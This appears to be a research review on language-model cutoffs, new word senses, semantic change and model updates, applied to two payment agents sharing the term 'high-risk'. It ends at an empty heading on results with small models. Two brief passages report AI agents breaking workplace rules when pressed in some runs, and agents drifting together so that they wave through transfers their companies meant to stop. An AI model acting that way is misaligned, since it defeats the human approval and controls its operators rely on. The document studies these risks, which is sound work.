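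The drop begins before the cutoff. Five models that Kim and colleagues examined year by year could define only 13–30% of the words from their own cutoff year. A training set contains little about the newest words, just as it contains little about recent events. The average for words from before the cutoff therefore combines fairly good knowledge of older words with poor knowledge of recent ones. Web search reduced the gap but did not close it.

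Models could also define some words from after their cutoff, for at least two possible reasons. A word may be older than its earliest known use, and people can often guess the meaning of a compound from its parts. Names for official programmes and social groups, such as the Korean for "rested youth" (young people outside the labour market), were easier than slang, much of which consists of abbreviations. An example sentence therefore helped less with these names, adding 13 points compared with 20 or 21 for other words.

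Models were far better at choosing a word for a sentence than at defining it. They chose correctly 85.9% of the time even for words they could not define. This shows that they can use context, but it is weak evidence that they understand the words, because a model can reach the right answer by ruling out the other three options.

The difficulty of such a test depends heavily on the wrong options. In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,785 new words from Korean newspapers. Some of the wrong options were close to the correct word in meaning or form, and the best model, GPT-5.4, chose correctly only 66% of the time. Most of the models' errors came from choosing these close options. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on a sample of the questions. Context seems to help models find the general area of meaning, but they often confuse similar words within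 it.

Lee and colleagues also had another language model mark definitions out of 10. Its marks were slightly higher than a human expert's and correlated with them at 0.71. GPT-5.4's average rose from 7.49 to 8.69 when it had an example sentence, and the average for all nine models rose from 5.93 to 7.18. Marks fell steadily for newer words when the models had no example, and the decline was smaller when they had one. Most of the nine models were released after most of the words had appeared, so the low scores probably reflect how rare the words are as well as the models' cutoffs.

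### New senses of old words

Both Korean teams left out new senses of existing words, because it is hard to establish when a new sense became common. A computer can search for the first recorded use of a new spelling, but a search for *ice* mostly finds the older sense, frozen water. Their results therefore provide little evidence about models' knowledge of new senses, where gaps are hardest to notice.

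Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) included 850 Chinese words with new senses among the 4,759 expressions in *CNeo-Bench*. One is *yang yu*, literally "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once. In one test, 18 models had to define each word without context. In a second, they saw four sentences containing the word, three in its standard sense and one in the new sense, and had to pick the odd one out.

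| Model | Defined the new sense | Picked the sentence with the new sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 67% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% | 91% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, could define fewer than a fifth of the new senses but picked the right sentence nine times out of ten. It had probably not learned most of the senses it picked out. A model can solve the second test by separating one sentence about dating from three about fish, even if it has not learned the new sense.

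Encouragingly, this suggests that even small models can detect an unusual use when they compare it with ordinary ones. But Zhao and colleagues told the models that one of the sentences used a new sense, and did not test whether models detect one without this warning. A model that reads a single message has neither the warning nor other sentences for comparison. Zhao and colleagues also did not separate senses from before and after each model's cutoff, so their figures combine the effects of outdated knowledge and poor knowledge of internet slang.

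In the definition test, a model that defines *yang yu* as fish farming gives a correct meaning of the word, but not the one in the answer key. On average, new senses were no harder to define than new words. GPT-5.1 defined 55% of the new senses and 49% of the newly coined words. But the likely errors differ, because a model can fall back on the existing meaning of a familiar word.

Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, studied how a model represents a familiar word in an unexpected context. They replaced one word in each of about 4,650 English sentences. In "The cat was purring loudly", for example, they might replace *cat* with *chair*, as if *chair* had acquired a new sense. They then measured the cosine distance between the model's vectors for the original word and its replacement in the same sentence. If context determined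 the meaning, the two vectors should be close.

The researchers tested BERT and two similar multilingual models by replacing words in context and measuring the distance between the vectors of the original word and its replacement. To compare layers, they divided each distance by the average for random replacements in that layer. When a synonym replaced a noun, adjective or adverb, the ratio was about 0.6–0.8 in the first layer and 0.5–0.6 in later ones, so context gradually brought the two vectors together. For random replacements, the ratio stayed roughly constant across layers. They concluded that context has little or no effect on a model's representation of a word with an entirely new sense.

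That conclusion is probably too strong. Dividing the distances for random replacements by the average distance for other random replacements should give a ratio near 1 in every layer, however much context matters. Another of their experiments suggests that context does have some effect. They placed 46 words in unsuitable contexts at varying rates, and the words' average vectors moved roughly in line with the amount of simulated change. Grouping the individual occurrences into senses worked much worse, usually producing only two clusters, which did not match the simulated senses. The models' vectors apparently reflected the change without clearly representing the new meaning.

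Random replacements are also an extreme case, since real words often gain senses related to their old ones. And these are small, early models. When Periti and colleagues had models suggest substitutes for words in context, LLaMA 2, a larger model from 2023, handled changed contexts much better than BERT did.

*KoAGE* offers some indirect evidence that old knowledge can interfere with new information. Models had to identify how speakers had formed a word, for example by shortening or combining other words. Giving the proprietary models the correct definition raised their accuracy by 10.8 points for words from after their cutoffs, but by only 3.3 points for earlier words. With definitions, they were slightly more accurate on the newer words, which they were less likely to know. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to correct, which could also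 matter for definitions written into an agreement. However, the test concerned how words are formed, and a model can accept a definition while still being wrong about the word's origin. The two groups also contained different words.

### Does semantic change predict how models age?

If semantic change causes much of the decline after a model's cutoff, models should do worst on the words whose meanings have changed most, and in the years when meanings changed most. Two studies from 2022 tested these predictions.

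Su, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Temporal Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models with Lexical Semantic Change*, measured how much individual words had changed in meaning. They selected keywords from time-stamped texts, clustered BERT's vectors for each word's occurrences, and ranked the words by how much the mix of clusters had changed between periods. They then had BERT predict words hidden in scientific abstracts from 2017, 2019 and 2021. Perplexity was much higher for the words that had changed most than for random words, frequent words or other keywords, and it rose over time for all four groups.

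They also tried training models more on the high-change words. Language models such as BERT are trained to fill in hidden words, which are normally chosen at random. The new method hid high-change words first. The table gives F1 scores for this method and for ordinary further training on text from the test period.

| Task | Ordinary further training | Practice on high-change words |
|---|---|---|
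| Scientific abstracts | 84.4 | 86.3 |
| Political affiliation | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| Political forum posts | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| Names in text | 81.4 | 82.2 |

The gains were consistent but small, between 0.8 and 1.9 points. With RoBERTa, a better-trained variant of BERT, the gain on scientific abstracts was less than half a point.

It is also doubtful how much of this improvement comes from changes in meaning. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method picked out some names and numbers whose meanings had not changed, and they attribute most of the improvement to a few topic words and newly emerging words. About 90% of a sample of 1,000 of their candidate words had hardly changed. On the scientific abstracts, the method raised the average score by 1.9 points when the practice text came from the test year, and by 1.0 points when it came from the same year as the old labelled examples. About half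 of the benefit therefore did not require recent text, and may simply come from practising on informative words.

In *Semantic Shift Stability*, Ishihara, Takahashi and Shirai (2022) compared whole years instead of individual words, to find a cheap way to decide when a model needs retraining. They trained word2vec vectors on each year of a news corpus, aligned the vectors of consecutive years, and averaged the cosine similarity over all the words the two years shared. A low average means that many words appeared in different contexts from one year to the next. Training one year's vectors took about 20 minutes on a laptop, whereas training their largest language model took 39 hours and cost $1,278.

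The 1,000 most frequent words served as fixed points for aligning the word vectors from different years, on the assumption that frequent words change meaning more slowly. This assumption, known as the law of conformity, has only modest support. But frequent words also have less noisy vectors, so they are reasonable fixed points even if the law is weak.

The researchers trained 12 versions of RoBERTa on Japanese financial news, starting with 2010 alone and adding one year of news for each new version. Similarity was lowest in 2012, 2016 and 2020, when the models' performance also tended to fall most. The correlation between similarity and the yearly loss of performance weakened from −0.78 for the model trained only on 2010 to −0.38 for 2010–2012, −0.13 for 2010–2015 and −0.04 for 2010–2017.

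The strongest correlation therefore came from the worst model, which was trained on only 151 megabytes of text and had a perplexity of about 800 even on news from its own year. That correlation also depends heavily on the pandemic, and weakens to about −0.39 without 2020. The later correlations are even less reliable because they rest on fewer years, and the last rests on only three. For word2vec vectors used to classify news articles, the correlations were −0.49 in Japanese and −0.89 in English, again over only about a decade.

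The words that caused the low similarity in 2016 and 2020 included *trump*, *infection* and *new coronavirus*. Ishihara and colleagues mostly detected cultural shifts caused by major news events. Their measure may still be useful for signalling that a model needs retraining, but it cannot distinguish outdated meanings from outdated facts.

The two studies show that models do worse when words begin to appear alongside different words, at least in some years and on some tasks. They do not establish that changes in meaning are the cause. *Efficient Continue Training of Temporal Language Model with Structural Information*, a 2023 follow-up, makes that explanation even less certain, because it links performance just as closely to words whose grammatical use had changed. Its training method also worked on LLaMA, a more modern type of model, but nobody seems to have repeated either of the 2022 analyses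 on models like those in use today.

A better test would need a list of new senses with reliable dates. Researchers could then give a model sentences that use the same word in its old and new senses, and compare how well the model interprets new senses that became common before its cutoff with how well it interprets those that became common afterwards. The sentences would have to be understandable without knowledge of recent events, and the model should get no hint that any of the words had changed.

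## What the findings imply for a term agreed between two AI agents

The two payment agents need to keep agreeing on which transfers are "high-risk", so that a person approves the same ones as before. They do not need to keep up with every new sense of every word. Nobody seems to have studied whether two agents still agree on a term like this after a change of model, so the implications for them are mostly inferred from experiments on other problems.

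### Four sources of divergence

Four kinds of change could lead the agents to apply the term differently. Researchers have studied all of them, but only indirectly.

| Change | Example | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Human usage moves | Banks and journalists begin to call smaller transfers "high-risk" | Changes in a word's contexts between periods |
| A new model has learned from later text | The replacement agent's training text includes another year of writing about fraud | Perplexity, recall of facts, knowledge of new words |
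| Fine-tuning or instructions differ | One company tells its agent not to delay customers | Rule-following by different models under the same instructions |
| New kinds of case appear | Customers start paying through a type of account that did not exist before | Accuracy on later examples, combined with other changes |

A shift in human usage does not affect an agent that is already running, because its weights stay the same. The shift can affect the agreement when a developer trains a new model on later text, or when the people who write the agents' instructions start using the term in the new way.

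New kinds of case can make the agents disagree about a term even if usage, models and instructions all stay the same. For example, two agents may have agreed on every transfer last year because no transfer involved a type of account introduced since. Studies that test models on text newer than their training data include such cases, but they rarely separate them from changes in language.

Replacing a model usually changes both its training text and its fine-tuning, so a disagreement that follows is not enough to identify the cause. Rechecking old transfers can narrow it down. If the agents now disagree about transfers they used to agree on, new kinds of case cannot be the reason.

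Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of such a replacement in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three open models the same role description and record of past decisions, then put them through 96 workplace scenarios in which someone pressed them to break a rule. Gemma 4 complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%. Replacing GLM or DeepSeek with Gemma changed the agent's behaviour by 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points respectively, more than the variation between repeated runs of one model. All three models had expressed a strong commitment to the rules before the scenarios in every run, so asking a new agent whether it will honour an agreement is not a useful check.

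Kang and colleagues found no significant difference between GLM and DeepSeek and concluded that an agent can keep its identity through a switch between them. But they compared rates of compliance, not decisions in each scenario. With failure rates of 6.2% and 5.5%, the two models could have behaved differently in as few as 0.7% of runs or as many as 11.7%. The experiment also tested whether the models obey rules under pressure, not how they decide what a term covers.

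Schoenegger and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small model on differently labelled examples, and the copies then disagreed about terms such as *harmful* and *misleading*. This confirms that fine-tuning can make two agents built from the same model understand a term differently, but the researchers chose the examples to produce that result. Agents may also influence each other while they work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that keep adapting to one another could gradually drift from what a task's author meant. The payment agents might then agree with each other and still let through transfers that the companies wanted to stop.

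### Broadening without a new sense

Changes in human usage can be hard to notice when a word keeps its dictionary meaning. The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the tendency of concepts related to harm to expand over time while their core definition stays the same. "High-risk" also concerns harm, so it could plausibly change in this way.

Baes and Haslam (2026), in *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, looked for this in 109,940 sentences containing *schizophrenia* from American news between 1985 and 2025. They represented each use as a vector and measured how spread out each year's vectors were. The spread grew over the four decades, even after they controlled for the word's frequency. The average pairwise distance between each year's uses and those of 1985 also grew.

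They also estimated how often writers used the word for the psychiatric condition, for a "split personality" (a common misconception), or as a metaphor for contradiction. They generated example sentences for each sense, averaged their vectors, and assigned a real sentence to a sense if its vector was close enough to that average, with cut-offs set with the help of human annotators' judgments. The psychiatric sense made up between 92% and 96% of the classified uses throughout, averaging 95%. The metaphor averaged 4% and split personality 1%. The word had spread to more contexts, such as legal and policy reporting, without any clear shift towards its other senses.

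The shares are less certain than they look. About 16% of the sentences were too unlike every sense to classify, and the average vectors for the psychiatric and split-personality senses were almost identical (cosine about 0.999). The cut-offs also fixed each sense's overall share in advance, so only the flat trend in the shares is evidence.

People could start applying "high-risk" to different cases even if its list of senses stayed the same. The payment agents would mainly need to know whether the term had come to cover milder risks. Its use in a wider range of contexts would not be enough to show this, since journalists may write about the same illness in more kinds of story.

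### Should an agreement use common words with one sense?

Only weak evidence supports choosing frequent words with a single sense for terms agreed between agents. The advice seems to follow from the laws of conformity and innovation, under which the meanings of such words should change most slowly, but nobody appears to have tested it on agreements between agents.

The advice to choose a common word conflicts with the advice to choose one with a single sense, because common words tend to have more senses. Under Zipf's meaning-frequency law, a word ten times as frequent as another has, on average, about three times as many meanings. There is also little evidence that choosing a word with one sense helps avoid change. The law of innovation, which holds that words with more senses change faster, mostly disappeared in comparisons with control corpora. A word with one sense may still be the better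 choice because it is less ambiguous when the agents adopt it.

The effect of frequency is probably real but too small to predict much about an individual word. Suppose frequency explains 10% of the variation in how far meanings move, roughly the difference between the real and shuffled corpora in the 2017 experiment. If the scores follow a bell curve and two candidate words differ in frequency by one standard deviation, the more frequent word will be the more stable one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If frequency explains 31%, as Rettenmeier found for averaged skip-gram vectors, the figure rises to 68%. Candidates for the same clause will often be closer in frequency than this, which makes the advice to choose the more frequent word even less useful.

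The laws also describe single words, whereas many agreed terms are phrases. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that two agents could agree on *high* and on *risk* and still disagree on "high-risk". Both words are common, but the meaning of the phrase depends on where someone sets a threshold, and word frequency doesn't affect that.

A better reason to avoid very rare words is that models often do not know them well. The Korean studies of new words found that models gave poor definitions of words that rarely appeared in their training text. This supports choosing words common enough for both models to have learned. Once a term is that common, replacing vague wording with conditions that both agents can check, such as an amount or the age of an account, is probably more useful than finding an even more common word.

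### Decades for words, months for models

The laws describe change from decade to decade, but models change much faster. In the financial study by Li and colleagues, the stated training cutoffs of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 are 16 months apart, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are only two months apart. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, note that an agent's stored records may build up over months or years while its operator replaces the model sooner. A five-year agreement could easily span several models.

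If a new use of "high-risk" grew steadily from nothing to 10% of all uses over a decade, it would gain about 1.3 percentage points in 16 months. A new model trained on the later text would hardly need to treat the phrase differently.

A model update can change far more in a single step. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of small open models on the same questions. On one set of basic programming problems, the older versions solved between 121 and 296, depending on the pair of models, and the newer versions got between 17 and 40 of those wrong. Each update therefore reversed more than 5% of the correct answers. These were programming mistakes, not new readings of a term, so the comparison only illustrates the difference in pace. Still, it suggests that over a few months, replacing a model is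 more likely to cause trouble than gradual change in the language.

Some human changes are sudden, however. In one example from *Asking For An Old Friend*, a tenant in Germany could object to the termination of a lease only in signed writing until the end of 2024, but could do so by email from 1 January 2025. A regulator could redefine "high-risk" just as suddenly, and no statistical law based on word frequency would predict the date.

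### Whether the human causes operate in models

The laws might still apply to models if whatever keeps common words stable among people also affects models. The two main candidates from previous research are imperfect learning of rare words and resistance to new uses of familiar ones. These mechanisms have been studied in people, so what follows about models is mostly inference.

Imperfect learning has a partial counterpart in language models, because each new model learns from fewer examples of rare words than of common ones. In Reali and Griffiths's mathematical model, learners hear only a small sample of the previous generation's speech, so an uncommon variant can vanish for good. Developers, however, can train every new language model on the same old books and web pages along with newer ones, so a use that has become rare in current writing can remain in the training text.

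Common words' resistance to new uses has no obvious counterpart in AI agents. People hear the usual meaning of a common word every day, which may correct any deviation. A deployed model's weights do not change however often it reads a word, and its operator can redefine a very common word in one line of instructions about as easily as a rare one.

Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, provide some related evidence from MoltBook, an online forum for AI agents. They trained word vectors on each of its first eight weeks and did the same for eight-week periods on Reddit, a forum for people. The average week-to-week change score was 0.226 on MoltBook and 0.120 on Reddit.

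Lin and colleagues then took the 200 words that had moved most on each forum and tested whether those that moved a lot in one week tended to do so again the next. The average correlation was 0.31 on Reddit and 0.17 on MoltBook, where it was no higher than when they shuffled the weeks. They suggest that people build on earlier conventions, while agents keep generating text from fixed weights. One example is *moltspay*, a MoltBook name that remained common while its neighbours changed from payment services to unrelated programming tools.

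This interpretation goes well beyond the data. MoltBook also had higher change scores when the researchers shuffled its text between weeks, so some of the difference comes from more varied text rather than change over time. A new Reddit forum about programming with AI had a correlation of only 0.08 in its first eight weeks, lower than MoltBook's, although it did differ from random order. The study also did not test whether frequent words were more stable among the agents. It offers no support for assuming that the laws apply to agents, but it is not strong evidence against it either.

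### Keeping the old model or replacing it

If updates are the main danger, the companies can keep using the old model. Many providers, however, offer a model under a general name that they later move to a newer version. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends specifying a fixed version instead, so that the model's weights and safety filters do not change without notice. The agent then reads "high-risk" as it did when the companies made the agreement, provided its instructions also stay the same.

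But an old model will have to process transfers unlike any in its training text. It may treat a new but ordinary type of account as suspicious, or fail to recognise a new kind of fraud. It will also lack information about changes in the law unless someone supplies it. Providers eventually withdraw old models, so keeping one may only postpone the problem. If only one of the companies keeps its model, the way the other's agent applies the term can still change.

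A newer model will probably have more information about new accounts and new frauds, but it may reclassify cases that the agents had already settled. Sheng and Lu found that updates produced new errors in quizzes, mathematics and programming, even though newer versions typically score higher overall. In one example, an older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey.

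They also tried to predict which answers an update would make worse, so that the system could send those questions to the old model. The best signal depended on the task. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two models gave to the same text helped more often with harder mathematics and code. Their tests did not include an agreed term, and most of their signals need access to a model's internal numbers, which providers of closed models rarely share.

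One compromise for the payment agents would be to run both models for a while and send every transfer on which the models differ to a person. This suggestion is an inference from such experiments, and its cost would depend on how often the models disagree. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes a related recommendation, that researchers who use models to label data decide in advance how much agreement must change after an update before they halt the work or return to the old version. Without such a rule, a company that has already paid for an upgrade may be tempted to explain the differences away.

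### Applying a text as it stood earlier

The choice would be easier if a newer model could reliably apply an agreement as it stood on an earlier date. Law provides a good test, because courts often have to apply the version of a statute that was in force when something happened. *Asking For An Old Friend* tests this with 312 questions about German statutes. A language model wrote 697 questions from successive versions of the law, and legal experts kept the 312 that were sound.

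For 197 of the questions, the correct answer depends on an earlier version of the law. One describes a police officer who orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although a judge is available. The order was unlawful then but would have been lawful after an amendment that August. The question gives the date but doesn't mention that the law has changed.

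The researchers tested each model without sources, with web search, and with each of two systems that retrieved statutes. Both systems extracted the date from the question and removed every version of the law not in force on that date. One then found relevant paragraphs by comparing vectors, while the other had the model choose them from the statute's table of contents. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks correlated at 0.85 with a legal expert's on a sample.

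The table gives the share of answers that received full marks on the 113 questions that involve a single provision. "Dated statutes" refers to the system that used a table of contents.

| Model | Outcome, no sources | Outcome, web search | Outcome, dated statutes | Version, no sources | Version, web search | Version, dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 35% | 45% | 48% |
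| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% | 15% | 63% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44% | 12% | 15% | 47% |

Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so models can get the outcome right by luck or for the wrong reason. The scores for applying the right version are therefore more informative. Even with dated statutes, the best model in the table got full marks for this on only about two thirds of the questions. On the 84 questions that involve several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 still reached the correct outcome 79% of the time with dated statutes and 26% without sources.

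The scores without sources probably understate the models' knowledge. The models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided, even though there were none in that setting, and to decline if they had too little information. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions. Excluding these raises its share of correct outcomes from 35% to about 45%, still far below its score with dated statutes.

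Web search helped less reliably. Its scores were about 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. A likely reason is that searches mostly return the current version of a law. In a smaller test, removing the date filter from the retrieval system also reduced accuracy substantially.

The study also covers the opposite problem, in which an older model must apply a newer text. On 115 questions about amendments made after the models' cutoffs, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome 40% of the time without sources and 83% with dated statutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved from 24% to 83%. An older model can therefore handle many changes if someone writes them down and gives it the right text.

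This is a good reason for the payment agents to store the definition with its date and supply it with every decision. The comparison is limited, though, because when German law changed, its wording changed too, and software could retrieve the earlier version. If the meaning of "high-risk" changes while the text of the agreement stays the same, there is no earlier wording to retrieve. The study did not test whether two models read an identical text in the same way.

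### What a written definition settles

Suppose the companies define a high-risk transfer as "any payment over $10,000 to a new recipient, or any payment that shows signs of fraud". The $10,000 threshold stays fixed even if the general meaning of "high-risk" changes. But the agents can still disagree about what counts as a sign of fraud, or whether an old customer who has opened another account is a new recipient. A definition still depends on how the agents interpret the words in it, and it cannot settle kinds of case that nobody anticipated.

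Models may not follow a definition consistently either. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this with reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. Each category had a name and a written definition, and they moved every definition to a different name, as if the definition of "march" now appeared under "rally". A model that followed the definitions would have used the new names.

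| Mistral-7B's answers | Protests | Political violence | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the moved definition | 11% | 13% | 3% |
| Kept the original category name | 56% | 21% | 30% |

The remaining answers matched neither or were invalid. On a smaller sample, Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, followed the moved definitions in about a quarter of the protest and violence cases and none of the manifesto cases. Fine-tuning two small models on the original labels made both keep the original names more often and usually didn't improve how well they followed the definitions.

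Examples helped much more. In another test, the researchers swapped two category names in each dataset and showed the model labelled examples along with the definitions. When the examples kept their old labels, Mistral scored 0.22 for protests and 0.37 for political violence under the new scheme, where 1 is perfect. When the examples matched the new definitions, the scores rose to 0.57 and 0.74. An agreement should therefore probably include decided cases as well as a definition, and anyone who changes the definition should check that the cases still fit.

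Exchanging names is an extreme change, and these are old models. Mishra and colleagues also did not test whether a model can follow a definition that slightly moves the boundary of a category, which is the more likely problem for "high-risk". *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this. In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers changed the definition of "entailment" from a conclusion that must be true to one that may be true. GPT-4 scored 0.83 against the original labels with both the correct definitions and slightly altered ones like this, so it had apparently relied on what it already knew about entailment. It declined to answer when the definitions were plainly wrong.

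Slightly wrong definitions lowered GPT-4's scores from 0.38 to 0.31 on posts about mental health and from 0.44 to 0.36 on hate speech, so the definitions had some effect. Current models may follow definitions more closely, but a company would need to test this with its own definition. A familiar phrase such as "high-risk" may be a worse name for a precise rule than an invented label, because a model has already learned a meaning for the phrase. This is a guess, but a reasonable one given these results.

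How an agent records its past decisions also matters. Goyal and Ray had two small models read records of 48 invented histories and answer 160 questions about each. When the models read each other's free-form notes instead of their own, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points and the other's fell by 13.3. With fixed-format records, the change was close to zero. About 80% of the notes' shortfall came from facts the writer had left out. Rewriting the inherited notes without the original history never brought the new model to 90% of the accuracy it reached with its own notes. The payment companies would do better to keep the original transfers and verdicts than an agent's summary of how it applied the term.

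### Mismatched versions in an industrial system

A definition also works only if both agents use the same one. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) reports problems found while checking a multi-agent system that analysed manufacturing data. Nothing ensured that the agents used the same version of the factory's definitions, so one agent could use the first version of the list of production stations while another used the second.

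The agents could also use different names for the same thing, such as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" and "North Machining Area", only one of which matched the official list. Two agents that received the same question could have different tools, so their answers differed in structure. Chethan shows that the system allowed such mismatches, but does not report how often the versions differed or whether this caused a wrong decision.

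Such an error can stay hidden, as it did on another platform. Someone asked an agent about faults at a factory's bonding station, and it searched the database for "BOND-1", a plausible name that it had made up. The station's real name was "S4", so the search found nothing, and the agent reported that quality was excellent, although the station had the most faults on the line that week. In a test of 72 database requests on that platform, 43% of the names were invented. Restricting the agent to names from the official list reduced this to zero.

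That fix works because a station's name is either on the list or not. The payment companies could similarly check that both agents have the same version of the definition, for example by including a version number in every message and rejecting any message whose number does not match. But deciding whether a particular transfer shows "signs of fraud" takes judgment, and two agents with the same version can still decide differently.

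## Testing whether two agents still apply a term alike

The most direct way to test whether two agents apply "high-risk" alike is to show both the same transfers and compare their decisions. In February 2026, Schoenegger and colleagues formalized this test, with a rule for how much evidence a term needs before agents may rely on it.

### Stimulus meaning

The idea comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In 1960 he imagined a linguist living among people whose language nobody had ever translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Quine called the pattern of what prompts assent and what prompts dissent "stimulus meaning", and the linguist can study it without knowing what goes on in the speaker's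 head.

Quine at first compared speakers by the stimulation of their senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that he soon saw this fails because different people have different nerves. He eventually compared their responses on shared occasions. This is easier with AI agents, since both can receive identical text.

A second difficulty does carry over to agents. Whether someone assents to "There's milk in the refrigerator" usually depends on what they remember, not on what they can see. Similarly, one payment agent may flag a transfer as "high-risk" because it has read a fraud warning about the recipient, while the other understands the term in the same way but doesn't flag the transfer because it hasn't seen the warning. To test only how the agents apply the term, the companies would have to include all the relevant information in the description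 of each transfer.

### How a term gets certified

Both agents receive the same set of events, each with a public identifier. For the payment agents, an event would be the description of one transfer. For each event, each agent assents to the term, dissents from it or stays neutral, and its verdict goes into a record that nobody can alter. Anyone with access to the record and the events can repeat the calculation. Because bank transfers are confidential, only the two companies and perhaps an auditor would have that access.

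The calculation uses three counts: the events on which at least one agent took a position ($n$), those on which both did ($k$), and those on which one assented and the other dissented ($c$). The observed contradiction rate is $\hat p=c/k$. Because a small sample can make this rate look low by luck, Schoenegger and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the true rate, known as the Wilson bound:

$$u=\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2k}+z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k}+\dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{k}}$$

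The constant $z$ sets the level of confidence and is 1.645 for 95%. A term passes if $u$ is at or below a chosen threshold and coverage, $k/n$, is above a chosen floor. The floor excludes terms on which one of the agents usually has no opinion.

Suppose the payment agents review 200 transfers. Both stay neutral on 40, and both take a position on 100 of the remaining 160, so coverage is 62.5%. If they contradict each other once, the bound is 4.4% and "high-risk" passes at a threshold of 5%. If they contradict each other three times, the bound is 7.3% and the term fails, even though the observed rate is only 3%.

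The terms that pass form a certified vocabulary. The agents may use only these terms for decisions on which they must agree, but they can still use other words for exploration or when little is at stake.

### How many comparisons a term needs

If the agents never contradict each other, the formula reduces to $u=z^2/(k+z^2)$. A threshold of 5% then requires $k$ to be at least 51.4, so a term needs 52 comparisons without a contradiction. The table gives the minimum for larger numbers of contradictions, along with the minimum under an exact method and the chance that a term passes the Wilson test at that sample size.

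| Contradictions allowed | Comparisons, Wilson | Comparisons, exact | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 | 6.9% | 35% |
| 1 | 87 | 93 | 6.4% | 48% |
| 2 | 118 | 124 | 6.2% | 58% |
| 3 | 147 | 153 | 6.1% | 66% |

Schoenegger and colleagues present the 95% as a guarantee, but the Wilson bound is an approximation. A term with a true contradiction rate of 5% has a 6.9% chance ($0.95^{52}$) of getting through 52 comparisons without a contradiction, so a term slightly over the limit passes more often than the promised 5% of the time. A stricter threshold does not solve this, because a term at the limit still has at least about a 6.7% chance of passing with no contradictions.

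Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021) explain in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that many recommend Wilson's method because its intervals are shorter on average, although for some true rates they miss the right value more often than the stated error rate allows. The exact Clopper-Pearson method never exceeds that error rate, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Here it needs only six or seven extra comparisons per term, which seems worthwhile for the guarantee.

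Even with better arithmetic, the theorem would not follow from the calculation. According to the theorem, a certified term has a contradiction rate within the threshold with at least 95% probability, but the calculation only limits how often a term over the threshold passes. Suppose the agents test 100 terms, of which 10 have a true contradiction rate of 1% and 90 have a true rate of 6%. If a term must go 52 comparisons without a contradiction to pass, about six of the first group and four of the second will pass. Almost 40% of the certified terms are then over the threshold. How far a company can trust a certificate therefore depends partly on how well the agents agreed before the test.

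The test also rejects many good terms. A term with a true disagreement rate of 2%, well within the limit, passes only 35% of the time with 52 comparisons. Rare terms may fail for lack of data. If both agents have taken a position on only 40 transfers, the bound is 6.3%, above the limit, even when they agree on every one.

### Results with simulated agents

Schoenegger and colleagues first tried the procedure on two simulated agents with six colour words. Each run had 1,000 events, 400 for testing the words and 600 for measuring disagreement afterwards. The threshold was 5% and the coverage floor was 10%. To imitate the variability of real models, they turned 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

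| Condition | Disagreement, all words | Disagreement, certified words only | Words certified, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules for both agents | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| One agent differs on some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random rules | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Two agents that each reverse 1% of their verdicts contradict each other on about 2% of events even if they follow identical rules. The certified words were therefore about as reliable as they could be. But when the rules were identical, all six words should have passed, and on average more than two did not pass.

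The last row shows the paper's largest improvement, a 96% reduction in disagreement. But in 95 of the 100 runs no word passed, so the agents had no words left to disagree about. This is the right outcome for agents that follow random rules, but it does not help them work together.

### Results with two small language models

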